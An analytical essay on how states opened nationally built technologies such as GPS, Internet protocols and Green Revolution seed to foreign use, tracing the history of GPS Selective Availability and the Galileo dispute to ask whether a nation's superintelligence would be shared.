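# Nationally developed strategic technologies later opened to global use, and whether superintelligence would follow

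## What a government opens when it shares a technology

Several technologies now used in almost every country began as the project of a single state. The US Department of Defense built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces. GPS satellites send timed signals that let a receiver compute its position. The department also paid for the research network that grew into the Internet. American foundations and the US government backed much of the plant breeding behind the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. In each case, people in other countries gained something valuable that mostly American money had produced.

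If one nation builds a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond the best human minds, do these cases give reason to expect that it will serve other nations too? That depends a good deal on what "serve" means, because what foreigners got varied from case to case.

### Use, copying, governance and ownership

Call the government that developed, funded or controls a technology its owner state. An owner state opens the technology when it lets foreigners do at least one of four things:

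- Use it as a service. A Kenyan fishing crew with a GPS receiver gets its position free of charge. The signal does not teach the crew how to build a navigation satellite, and it gives Kenya no vote on how Washington runs the system.
- Copy it. Indian breeders who received wheat bred in Mexico could multiply the seed and cross it with local varieties, without a seat on any board in Mexico or New York.
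- Help govern it. Foreign governments sit on an advisory committee of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the Internet's domain names. The seat carries no share in the company that runs .com.
- Own part of it. Members of Intelsat, the communications satellite organisation founded in 1964, held shares in its satellites. Holding a share did not teach a member how to build one.

A government can also share know-how, a say in governance or profits without giving others use of the technology. Knowing how to copy an AI model often isn't enough to use it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that details of how a developer trained a model are of limited practical help to anyone without the chips and data to repeat the training. A say in governance can even reduce use, because the people who get it may vote for restrictions.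 A foreign fund that buys non-voting shares in an AI company collects dividends without getting access to the company's models or a vote.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest published scheme to this one. It found that AI companies used "democratisation" for four different goals: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. That scheme has profits where the list above has ownership, and the two can be shared separately. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal the paper discusses, AI firms would bind themselves to donate part of their profits in any year when those profits passed a large fraction of world economic output, such as 1%. Foreigners could receive that money without owning anything.

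Two older inventions show the difference between letting people use a technology and letting them copy it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them under draperies during deliveries. Their patients benefited, but other doctors could not copy the instrument, and more than a century passed before a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723. Volvo did the opposite with the three-point seat belt in 1959, filing an open patent that let every other carmaker build the belt without royalties. The patent did not give those carmakers any ownership of Volvo or say in its decisions.

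The same choice has already appeared in a proposal for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led project in which allied countries would jointly acquire a computing cluster and train a leading model on it. Users in the member countries could then query a centrally hosted model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model without holding a copy. Alternatively, the project could transfer the model to a licensed body in each country, which would adapt it and offer access there. Users might notice no difference between the two arrangements, but their governments would, because only the transfer puts a copy of the model on their own soil.

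A state can also benefit foreigners without opening the technology. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could easily use to find new toxins. Few people need the tool, so a designated user could run it under tight control while the medicines went to whoever needed them. A state that owned a superintelligence could likewise keep the system to itself and export the cures it found. Other nations would gain a great deal without using, copying, governing or owning the system.

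### What sharing costs, and whether the owner can take it back

Economists classify goods by two properties, rivalry and excludability, which largely determine what an owner gives up by sharing. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) defines a good as rival if one person's use of it precludes another's, and non-rival if one person's use does not limit another's. A good is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Rivalry depends only on the technology, while excludability also depends on law. For example, anyone can copy a program's code, but copyright or encryption may still prevent them from using it.

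Romer's illustration is a disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a design and builds a factory that makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output it needs a second factory and a second workforce, but it can use the same design again. Write *A* for the non-rival inputs, such as designs, *X* for the rival ones, such as factories and workers, and *F* for output. Then, for any multiple λ greater than 1,

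*F*(*A*, λ*X*) = λ*F*(*A*, *X*).

Doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output. If better designs also raise output, doubling the designs as well more than doubles it. A state that has paid for a design can therefore serve a second country for the price of the rival inputs. In *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (1990), Romer points out that two identical countries working in isolation solve every engineering problem twice, when one team could have solved it for both while the other worked on something else.

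Sharing a non-rival good can still do harm. The same paper mentions two former Du Pont employees who threatened to reveal how the company made Lycra unless it paid them $10 million. Du Pont could have kept making Lycra if the secret had got out, but it risked losing its lead over competitors. Likewise, a state that shares a technology with military value can keep using it but risks losing its advantage.

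Two further properties, revocable access and dual use, matter more to governments than to firms. Access is revocable if the owner state can later reduce or end it. Dennis and colleagues count this as an advantage of sharing computing power through the cloud, where the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access at will, but they also warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones. A technology is dual-use if it has both military and civilian uses. Nuclear technology is the standard example, and *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how governments spread nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

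Four goods, sorted by these properties, come out quite differently:

| Good | Rival? | Excludable? | Revocable? | Dual use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast positioning signal | No | Only if the owner encrypts or degrades it | Yes | Yes |
| Published Internet protocol | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bag of wheat seed | The grain is; the variety is not | The bag is; the variety hardly, after one harvest | Not after one harvest | Barely |
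| Hour of computing time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The signal's owner can still switch it off, even though the signal looks like the purest public good of the four because one more receiver takes nothing from the others. No one can switch off a protocol, meaning a set of rules by which computers exchange data, once its authors publish it, and a hostile navy can run its networks on it as well as a university can.

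Seed is hard to classify. It is a rival good, because two farmers cannot sow the same grain, but giving away wheat seed in effect gives away the design too. Wheat largely pollinates itself, so the grain a farmer saves from the harvest grows into nearly the same variety the next year. Hybrid maize loses much of its yield when its grain is replanted, so buyers still depend partly on the seller every season.

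Computing time is at the opposite end from the protocol. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can control AI chips because they are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are non-rival and inherently hard to control. Meta's experience with its LLaMA language model supports their claim about models. Meta approved researchers case by case before giving them the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that let anyone with hardware and ordinary software run the model. Seger and colleagues recount that the weights were on a public file-sharing network a week later, which made them permanently available to everyone.

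An AI service combines the two extremes. The weights are a design that any number of countries could share, but each answer occupies a chip that cannot answer someone else at the same time. Romer's paper on nonconvexities compares goods of this sort to the right to swim laps in a pool, where the owner can lock the gate, a second swimmer costs less than the first, and the lanes eventually fill up. Additional users do not crowd GPS, but a state that offered its AI to the world from its own data centres would have to build more of them or let its own users wait.

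### Who gives the orders to a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and might speed up economic growth by several orders of magnitude. They assume that such machines arrive, without arguing that this is likely, and ask what good policy would then look like.

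The definition leaves open how the system takes its instructions. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, separates an oracle, which answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign, in his vocabulary, has a standing mandate to act in the world towards broad and possibly very distant goals. A sovereign superintelligence is thus one that acts on its own authority and does not wait for commands. (Officials use "sovereign AI" for something unrelated, namely AI that a country controls for itself.)

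The four kinds of opening fit an oracle or a genie fairly well. The owner state can rent out the system's services, hand over a copy, invite others to help set the rules or sell shares. The idea of foreign "use" is harder to apply to a sovereign, because nobody, including the owner's own citizens, makes requests of it. What foreigners get from it depends on its goals.

People who hope that a nation's superintelligence will serve the world might mean that foreigners may use it, or that its goals take their interests into account. Suppose a state lets anyone abroad hire its genie, a system that carries out commands. A foreign hospital uses it every day for diagnoses, while the same system, on its owner's orders, plans a blockade of the hospital's country. Foreigners have full use of the system, but its goals do not protect them. Now suppose the state instead has a sovereign, a system that acts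 on its own to fulfill a mandate. It accepts no requests from abroad, but its mandate is to prevent epidemics everywhere. The hospital's patients are safer even though the hospital cannot use the system.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a similar distinction. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which is different from a mere opportunity to benefit or a right to a say in how others govern it. A sovereign with the right goals could deliver the benefit without offering the opportunity or the say. But someone has to choose those goals, and foreigners who want them to reflect their interests would probably care more about a say in that choice than about an account on the system.

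GPS satellites, protocols and wheat have no goals, so no state in these three cases decided whether a technology should pursue foreigners' welfare. The cases are evidence about whether states give foreigners access. Extending them to a sovereign superintelligence requires an additional reason to think that a state willing to sell foreigners a service would also make their welfare one of the system's goals.

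### The argument from precedent

In its simplest form the argument has three lines:

1. Opening these technologies paid the state that owned them.
2. A superintelligence would share the features that made opening pay.
3. So a state that owned a superintelligence would open it.

The argument from precedent is a forecast about self-interest, so it does not depend on whether the owner *ought* to share. A government could accept all of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's moral arguments and still keep its system closed, or it could open the system for profit without considering morality. Dennis and colleagues similarly distinguish the wish to help poorer countries grow, or shape AI for themselves, from a leading state's interest in winning partners, markets and support for its own rules. The argument relies only on the second kind of interest.

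The argument also holds only if "open" means the same thing in all three lines, and it is easy to shift the meaning without noticing. Free use of GPS is a precedent for letting foreigners use a service that the owner can still degrade or withdraw. It does not support the prediction that a state would hand over the weights of its most powerful system, because the state could not get them back, just as it could not get back the seed.

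## GPS: a military system made free to use

The US military still operates GPS, which the government opened to the rest of the world in stages. Civilians could receive a GPS signal from the beginning, but the Pentagon deliberately made it less accurate until May 2000, when the government decided it could do without this restriction. The military still keeps a separate, better protected signal for its own forces and its allies.

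### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts the time and its position in orbit. A receiver compares when a signal left the satellite with when it arrived, then multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite.

Three such distances would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. In practice it has a cheap one, and a clock that is wrong by a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore listens to a fourth satellite and treats its own clock error as one more unknown. Put the receiver at (*x*, *y*, *z*) and satellite *i* at (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ). If the receiver's clock runs ahead by *b*, and *c* is the speed of light, the measured distance to the satellite is

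*r*ᵢ = √[(*x* − *x*ᵢ)² + (*y* − *y*ᵢ)² + (*z* − *z*ᵢ)²] + *cb*.

Four satellites give four equations, which the receiver solves for *x*, *y*, *z* and *b*, giving it the exact time as well as its position. Weeden, a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation who traced the history of GPS policy in 2025, thinks timing is probably the most economically valuable part of GPS, because transport, telephone networks and financial firms all depend on it.

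*The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House, explains how a receiver measures the signal's travel time. Each satellite transmits a long sequence of ones and zeros that looks random. The receiver generates the same sequence and shifts its copy in time until the two line up, and the size of the shift is the travel time.

The satellites originally transmitted two of these sequences. The civilian one, the coarse acquisition or C/A code, is 1,023 bits long and repeats every millisecond, so a receiver can try every possible alignment in a fraction of a second. The military one, the precision or P code, runs for a week before it repeats. It has roughly 6 trillion possible alignments, so a military receiver normally locks on to the C/A code first and reads a message in that signal showing how far through the P code the satellite is.

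The Pentagon encrypts the P code, and the encrypted version is called P(Y). Without the key, a receiver cannot generate the matching copy it needs to line up with the signal. The satellites send P(Y) on two frequencies, which the upper atmosphere delays by different amounts, so a receiver with the key can use the difference to calculate the delay and remove it. P(Y) also resists jamming better, by about 10 decibels according to Porteous and Kaplan (2026) in *GPS and the Limits of Control*, which means a jammer needs roughly ten times the power to block it.

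### The error that the Pentagon added

The engineers had expected the civilian code to give positions no better than about 100 metres. In tests during the 1970s, Pace and colleagues recount, cheap receivers using that code got within 20 to 30 metres. This worried the Defense Department, which brought in the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council to set a national policy on how much accuracy the public should have. The resulting policy, Selective Availability, reduced civilian accuracy to about 100 metres.

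Selective Availability falsified the time and orbit data that GPS satellites broadcast. The Pentagon made the satellite clocks run slightly fast or slow by amounts that kept changing, so receivers measured the wrong signal travel time. It also added small errors to the orbit data, so receivers used the wrong position for each satellite. Military receivers had keys that let them remove both errors.

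Pace and colleagues give a budget of typical errors, in metres, for a civilian receiver with and without Selective Availability and for a military one:

| Source of error | Civilian, error on | Civilian, error off | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper atmosphere | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.01 |
| Genuine clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Lower atmosphere, reflections and receiver noise | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
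| Total error in one distance | 25.3 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Horizontal position error (95% of the time) | 101.2 | 32.5 | 16.4 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the civilian total is √(24.0² + 7.0² + 3.6² + 2.0²) ≈ 25.3 metres. Multiplying by 2 for the typical spread of the satellites across the sky, and by 2 again for the 95% margin, gives about 101 metres. Most of this came from the deliberate error. Without it, civilian positions would have been accurate to within about 32 metres, still only half as accurate as military ones, because the civilian signal used a single frequency and receivers could not correct for the effect of the upper atmosphere.

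### How civilians took the error out again

Selective Availability gave neighbouring receivers the same error at the same moment, a weakness that was predictable from its design.

Suppose the Pentagon makes one satellite transmit 200 nanoseconds late. Light travels 60 metres in that time (3 × 10⁸ m/s × 200 × 10⁻⁹ s), so every receiver using the satellite measures a distance 60 metres too long. A reference station stands on a harbour wall, at a position surveyors have fixed to within centimetres. From that position and the satellite's, the station calculates that the satellite should be 21,000,000 metres away. It measures 21,000,060 metres, so it broadcasts a correction of minus 60 metres for that satellite. A fishing boat 30 kilometres offshore can apply the correction to its own measurement and remove the clock error, even though the crew has no key and doesn't know how the Pentagon generates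 the error.

The corrections also cancel the error from false orbit data, since that error is nearly the same for receivers close together. They remove most of the atmospheric delay for the same reason. Because the errors change, the station has to keep sending new corrections. A civilian with a correction signal could therefore get accuracy of a few metres or less, which was better than the undegraded civilian signal alone and often better than an ordinary military receiver.

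In a report for NASA, *The Application of NAVSTAR Differential GPS to Civil Helicopter Operations*, Beser and Parkinson (1981) had already analysed Selective Availability alongside these differential corrections, years before the satellite system was complete. By the mid-1990s the Coast Guard was building a network of correction stations for ships, and private firms were selling corrections by subscription. In a market forecast, *Report From Mr. Michael Dyment, Booz Allen & Hamilton*, Dyment (1995) put the price of metre-level service at $50 to $150 a month.

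The Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, planned a much bigger system, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS). It would collect measurements from reference stations around the country, compute corrections at master stations and broadcast them to aircraft from geostationary satellites. In 1995 the agency awarded a $475 million contract to develop it. The Department of Transportation was now paying to remove an error that the Department of Defense was deliberately adding to GPS signals. Weeden writes that the Pentagon regarded WAAS as a threat to national security.

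WAAS was meant to do more than remove the error, though. Airlines also need a warning within seconds if a satellite fails, and they need to know their position to about a metre during some approaches. Ending the deliberate error would have made WAAS simpler and cheaper, but airlines would still have needed it. The FAA kept building WAAS after Selective Availability ended. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), a Transportation official put his department's spending on correction systems that year at $100 million to $120 million.

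### From the 1973 memo to the 1996 directive

Popular histories often date civilian GPS from 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed over Soviet military facilities on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. Two weeks after the attack, the Reagan White House announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS when it became operational, which the White House expected to happen in 1988.

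Weeden argues that the 1983 announcement changed perceptions of GPS but not the policy. Deputy Defense Secretary William Clements had told designers to consider civilian users in the April 1973 memo that founded the programme. In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that GPS could greatly improve civil air navigation. The Defense Department announced a policy of civilian access in 1981. Weeden knows of no directive behind the 1983 press release, and former officials from several administrations could not recall it changing anything about the programme. Missing records are fairly weak evidence, but the 1973 memo and the 1981 policy are enough to support his argument.

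He does think the statement mattered politically. It made an obscure military system famous and let the US government contrast American openness with Soviet conduct. Former officials told him that for years afterwards their colleagues cited it in arguments between departments as the founding commitment to civilian use. Although the press release changed no policy, it made it harder for anyone in government to propose closing the signal.

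Congress ordered a study of GPS user fees in 1984. Some Pentagon officials, who saw civilian users as free riders, later revived the idea of charging, but it never got far. Pace and colleagues thought that enforcing payment for the existing signals would be difficult or impossible. They also thought a fee would make room for a rival system, which would find it hard to compete with free GPS.

The 1991 Gulf War left the Pentagon dependent on civilian equipment. Troops needed GPS in a desert without landmarks, but the military had only 550 of its own portable receivers. Porteous and Kaplan describe soldiers who reportedly asked their parents to mail them commercial receivers, which they taped to their vehicles. One, made for boaters and hikers, cost $3,000. By 1994 the armed forces were using tens of thousands of civilian receivers, all of which relied on the signal that Selective Availability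 was designed to degrade.

Porteous and Kaplan take this as an early sign that Selective Availability could not last. The situation was awkward, but the Pentagon could also have solved the problem by buying more military receivers, as Pace and colleagues recommended in 1995. They wanted the armed forces to rely less on civilian receivers and the C/A code, partly so that the United States could still degrade the civilian signal in a war.

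The government received conflicting advice that year. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), requested by Congress, recommended setting the error to zero at once and abandoning the capability after three years. Pace and colleagues advised keeping Selective Availability until the United States had consulted other countries and demonstrated another way to stop enemies from using GPS. Both groups agreed that corrections were making Selective Availability less and less useful, but they disagreed about whether to give it up before a replacement was ready.

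President Clinton's directive of March 1996 was closer to the RAND advice. According to the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), the government intended to end Selective Availability within a decade while giving the military time to prepare. From 2000, the president would decide every year whether to keep it. The civilian signal would stay free of direct user fees worldwide, and the government would promote GPS as an international standard. The directive also required the Pentagon to develop ways to prevent hostile use without unduly disrupting civilian use, and it created a board to manage the system, jointly chaired by the Departments of Defense and Transportation.

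### The switch-off in May 2000

The Pentagon started the process that ended Selective Availability. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said at the White House briefing that he had asked the military's joint staff for a plan in December 1998. Working groups from the armed services and the intelligence agencies spent 14 months on it, and in February 2000 they recommended setting the error to zero. Clinton approved the change on Friday, 28 April. On Monday, 1 May, Air Force controllers prepared to send the command to the satellites, to take effect at midnight Greenwich time. The change required new software settings but no new hardware, and it came almost six years before the deadline.

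When the United States stopped degrading civilian GPS signals in 2000, every civilian receiver in the world became more accurate overnight. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) promised an improvement of up to ten times, enough for an emergency crew to tell which side of a motorway to go to. Officials at the briefing said errors would be 10 to 20 metres instead of 100, somewhat better than the 32 metres in the 1995 error budget. Porteous and Kaplan report that GPS now has about 6 billion daily users, who can locate themselves to within three to five metres.

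Foreigners gained the same accuracy as Americans but had no part in the decision. Money said American diplomats had informally told allied governments about it that spring, more to notify than to consult them, and that none had objected. The 1996 directive had promised to consult foreign governments about GPS but gave them no seat on the board.

The US government also published the technical specification of the civilian signal, so any company could build a receiver without asking for a licence. Japanese electronics firms benefited greatly. In a count of internationally filed GPS patents that Pace and colleagues published, the Japanese company Pioneer ranked first with 53 groups of related patents, and the American company Motorola ranked second with 19.

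The Pentagon kept the encrypted military signal, which it shares with selected allied forces. It also kept the power to block the civilian signal in a particular region. Money said any decision to use that power would go up the military chain of command to the White House. Weeden adds that US export controls still restrict the sale of civilian receivers with well-known protections against jamming.

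### Why the United States gave up the error

Officials and historians have offered at least five reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The commercial case rests largely on Dyment's forecast, which the consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton prepared for the National Research Council in May 1995. It put the North American market for GPS equipment and services over roughly the next decade at $42 billion with Selective Availability on and $64 billion with it off. Porteous and Kaplan cite the $22 billion difference as a measure of the burden the policy imposed.

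Pace and colleagues doubted Dyment's forecast, which assumed that better accuracy would bring in many new buyers at any given price. Manufacturers expected most of the growth to come from falling prices, whether or not the error stayed. Their trade association's projection, which assumed no change in policy, comes to $67.3 billion when extended to 2003. That figure includes exports and so is not directly comparable with Dyment's, but it suggests that the Pentagon's policy was not stifling the industry. Manufacturers were ambivalent about ending Selective Availability, because some of them sold the equipment that corrected it. Pace and colleagues found no compelling economic reason to switch it off.

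The government clearly wanted the market to grow. *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), a White House fact sheet for the announcement, reported more than 4 million users and projected that sales would double from $8 billion within three years. But the market had reached that size while the government was still deliberately degrading the civilian signal.

Selective Availability also gave little protection against enemies. Defense officials told the National Research Council that an enemy would probably use the ordinary civilian signal, because correcting the error took extra skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy local correction stations. The Council answered that anyone capable of building GPS-guided weapons could also set up a correction system and hide it. Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, was also broadcasting an undegraded signal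 of similar quality that anyone could use. Pace and colleagues calculated that GPS would improve the accuracy of missiles such as the Scud by 20 to 25%, and that most of this improvement was available from the degraded signal without any correction.

This explains why the error was of so little use by 2000, but not why the government acted when it did. The same experts had made the same points five years earlier, and the Pentagon had kept the error on.

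The timing of the decision depended on the Defense Department's ability to jam GPS in one area without affecting the rest of the world. Money told reporters that this work was the only thing holding up the decision, and that the final convincing test took place shortly before the joint staff reported in February 2000. He said American forces could block the signal in a Balkan war without someone using GPS in Berlin or Athens noticing. Money was defending the decision on the day it was announced, so he was not an impartial source, but the documents support his account. The 1996 directive had asked for this capability, and Clinton's statement cited its successful demonstration, along with threat assessments that expected minimal harm to national security.

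Jamming was better targeted than Selective Availability, which degraded the signal for every civilian on Earth to inconvenience a few enemies. A jammer affects only the area within its range, but there it denies the enemy all satellite navigation, including corrected GPS and GLONASS. In *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a joint summary for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council, the panel chairmen complained that the Pentagon was using Selective Availability as a "crutch" when it should have been developing jamming.

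Under the new approach, a jammer strong enough to block the civilian C/A code for an enemy might also block nearby American receivers, because the civilian and military codes shared a central frequency. The Pentagon solved this with a new military signal, M-code, which puts its power into two bands on either side of that frequency. American forces could then jam the centre and keep navigating with M-code.

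Porteous and Kaplan also see M-code as a motive. Defence budgets were flat or falling in the 1990s, and the Pentagon needed money to modernise a system it had only just finished. They point to a 1997 agreement under which the Transportation Department would fund a second coded civilian signal while the Defense Department investigated an improved military one. The agreement also barred the satellites from sending the C/A code on the second frequency until the new military capability was working. On this reading, civilian demand gave the Pentagon a politically attractive reason to spend billions on its own needs. The M-code control system alone cost $6.3 billion before the Space Force cancelled it in April 2026.

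The agreement shows the two departments tying civilian and military improvements together. It is weaker evidence that the Pentagon gave up Selective Availability to get the money, and Porteous and Kaplan claim only that it suggests a link. Weeden's account of the following years fits poorly with the idea of a clear bargain. Defense officials kept complaining that the military should not have to pay for civilian signals, and civilian agencies complained that the Pentagon controlled the whole GPS budget and moved slowly on decisions it disliked.

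The remaining motive was to get other countries to use GPS. The 1996 directive committed the United States to promoting GPS as an international standard, and Weeden describes the idea behind it as making GPS so accurate and reliable that everyone would use it. This would benefit American companies and might also help American strategists. If no other country saw a need for its own satellites, the whole world would depend on a system that the US military controlled and could block wherever it chose. The National Research Council had advised that ending Selective Availability would look like a gesture of good faith and might forestall rival systems. The joint summary for Congress warned that keeping Selective Availability added to foreign doubts about relying on GPS.

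At the May 2000 briefing, James Baker, who ran the government's ocean and weather agency, said that the possibility of foreign systems had not really driven the decision. He may have been right about the timing. But if he meant that rivals did not matter to the policy as a whole, his claim is hard to reconcile with what the government's advisers had told it in 1995 or with the directive that followed. If the policy was meant to prevent competition, it had already failed, since the European Union had started its Galileo programme in 1999.

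Porteous and Kaplan, writing in September 2026, and Weeden, writing a year earlier, broadly agree on the events but emphasize different causes. Porteous and Kaplan see the speed of American innovation as the underlying cause. Companies built receivers faster than the military could, engineers found ways round the error, and the Pentagon's own technologists made it obsolete. They consider Selective Availability a success as a temporary measure because it allowed time for something better to be developed. In Weeden's account, the main actors are government departments with different interests, and the policy also reflects a belief, common in Washington after the Cold War, that only the United States would ever be able to deny satellite navigation to others.

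The innovation story explains well why the deliberate error in the civilian signals failed. It explains less about the encrypted code, which Porteous and Kaplan concede was harder to get around and which the Pentagon never opened, and little about why the US government spent years promoting GPS abroad. Weeden explains the promotion as an attempt to control global navigation, though he has less evidence for that than for the quarrels between departments. He is also more worried than Porteous and Kaplan about the results. Other countries learned to jam GPS and to spoof it, which means broadcasting false signals that make receivers compute the wrong position. He cites a 2024 report by OpsGroup, an association of people who work in international flight operations, which found that such attacks were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day. And because the Pentagon wanted to be able to block the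 civilian signals itself, it had less reason to protect them.

Judging by both accounts, commercial hopes and the campaign to make GPS a world standard gave the government reasons to improve the civilian signal, and differential corrections meant that it lost little by doing so. The Pentagon still waited until it could deny GPS to particular users before it stopped degrading the signal for everyone.

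### What GPS has been worth to the United States

The usual figure for the benefits of GPS is $1.4 trillion, which covers private-sector use in the United States from 1984 to 2017. It comes from a 2019 study by the research institute RTI International, sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Weeden reports that its authors regard the figure as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, because the effects are hard to measure and the technology around GPS was changing quickly.

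The total averages about $41 billion a year over those 34 years, although most of the benefit presumably came late, when there were many more users. Leveson, in *The Economic Benefits of GPS*, estimated the American benefit in 2013 alone at about $56 billion, or 0.3% of GDP, for a subset of uses. The two estimates cover different things but are similar in size. The system cost more than $10 billion to develop and deploy by 1995 and, according to the May 2000 briefing, about half a billion dollars a year to run and modernise. The benefits would far exceed these costs even if the larger estimate were several times too high.

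Neither figure separately measures the gain from ending Selective Availability or what the United States gained from letting foreigners use GPS. Most of the benefits they count would have come from American farmers, airlines and telephone companies using GPS at home. In practice, the government could not easily have opened GPS to those users without opening it to everyone else, because a satellite's broadcast reaches everyone beneath it. To keep foreigners out, it would have had to encrypt the civilian signal and give keys to millions of Americans, any of whom could have lost or sold one.

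## Why Europe, China and India built their own satellite navigation

By the end of 2001 anyone in the world could use GPS free of charge and without the deliberate error, but the European Union was preparing to spend more than €3 billion on its own satellite navigation system. American officials argued against the project, and according to the Los Angeles Times (2002) they pointed out that GPS was already free worldwide.

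That argument compares the price of two signals. A government that depends on GPS also has to ask what would happen if Washington withdrew it. Let *q* be the chance in any year that the owner state cuts off or degrades the service, *L* the loss this would cause, and *C* the yearly cost of a system of one's own. As insurance alone, the second system is worth buying if

*qL* > *C*.

As an illustration, if a system costs €500 million a year and temporarily losing satellite navigation would cost €50 billion, a government should build its own when it puts the yearly chance of that loss above 1%. Making GPS more accurate does not reduce that chance, and it probably makes the loss more expensive because more lorries, telephone networks and banks come to rely on the signal. The case for building is stronger for armed forces, since they may need navigation most in a war that gives Washington a reason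 to deny it.

A second navigation system is worth having even if the United States never cuts off access to GPS. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted in a July 2002 analysis that GPS might fail, with terrible consequences for public safety and the economy, and that a European system would provide a backup.

### Europe asks for a share of GPS, then builds Galileo

Europe first tried to avoid building a duplicate of GPS. Weeden recounts that Europeans had been interested in satellite navigation since the 1980s and explored both an international system and participation in GPS. The United States blocked both. Europeans could already use the GPS signal, but they also wanted a part in managing and operating the system, and in the mid-1990s a delegation from Brussels went to Washington to discuss this.

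The EU started its Galileo programme in 1999. Weeden describes it as one of several European space projects meant to strengthen sovereignty and help European industry. He writes that American attempts to talk the Europeans out of it only hardened their support. In 2001, French President Jacques Chirac warned that without Galileo the EU would become an "industrial and economic vassal" of the United States (Aviation Today, 2002).

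Chirac was talking about industry, but that motive is hard to separate from the fear of losing a signal in a war. A study from Air University Press lists better performance, independence and a share of a growing market among Europe's reasons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, or CSIS (2004), thought the fundamental reason was political and, at some level, reflected distrust of the United States. The weak business case supports that reading. Galileo's backers expected it to earn a profit while competing with GPS, which was free, and Brookings found it difficult to see an economic rationale for the project.

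### The dispute over the military signal

Galileo would have an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), for governments. The EU planned to put PRS on the same frequencies as M-code, the signal American forces would rely on while they jammed civilian signals. Jamming PRS would then also jam M-code. Weeden says the EU wanted to sell Galileo as "jam-proof" on this basis, though he is unsure whether the plan would have worked.

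Washington saw Galileo as a military problem, separate from commercial competition. On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to several European defence ministers. His letter, quoted in AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts* (2001), objected to Galileo services that would overlay M-code, the military GPS signal, and warned of the consequences for NATO operations. A British minister later confirmed in parliament that his government had received a letter from Wolfowitz. Hansard (2002), the parliamentary record, also records that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld raised Galileo again at a NATO meeting in June 2002.

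In a reply printed in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, the European Commission complained that the American approach began on the eve of a meeting of EU transport ministers on 6 and 7 December, and said acceptable technical solutions were possible. Dombey (2001) reported in the *Financial Times* that at the meeting six countries, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, opposed releasing €450 million for Galileo's development. Money had already held the project up for a year, so the American letter may not explain their opposition. According to Weeden, several of the defence ministers agreed with Wolfowitz but had no part in decisions about Galileo.

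The EU approved the development phase in March 2002, while the overlay dispute was still unresolved. In July 2003 an American delegation tried to persuade the Italian foreign ministry that the dispute needed a political solution. According to a diplomatic cable published by Scoop, the ministry's political director, Gianfranco Aragona, did not think the dispute was ready for high-level intervention and refused to hold the classified talks at NATO.

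The two sides reached an agreement in June 2004. The EU agreed to move PRS so that it no longer directly overlapped M-code. Both sides promised a free, open civilian service. They also promised that their civilian signals would be compatible, meaning that they would not interfere with each other, and interoperable, meaning that one receiver could use both. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* gives the negotiated limit on interference in the shared band as a 0.1-decibel drop (about 2%) in the signal-to-noise ratio, even for the worst-placed user.

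Clinton's 1996 directive promoted GPS as the standard for the world. According to Weeden, President Bush's navigation policy of December 2004 aimed to keep the United States the leading provider of military satellite navigation, while its civilian signals would match or beat foreign ones and remain essential components of international services. Weeden reads the addition of "military" and "components" as an admission that Washington could not control satellite navigation worldwide and would have to compete for users.

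By building Galileo, Europe got the United States to negotiate with it over signals, which it had failed to achieve by asking. It still had no vote on GPS. The United States also got what it most wanted, the freedom to jam Galileo's open signal and PRS without jamming its own forces.

### What happened in the Taiwan Strait and at Kargil

China and India each have a story in which the United States cut off the country's access to GPS during a crisis, and the country resolved never to depend on it again. Both stories would strongly support the argument about revocable access, but neither is well documented.

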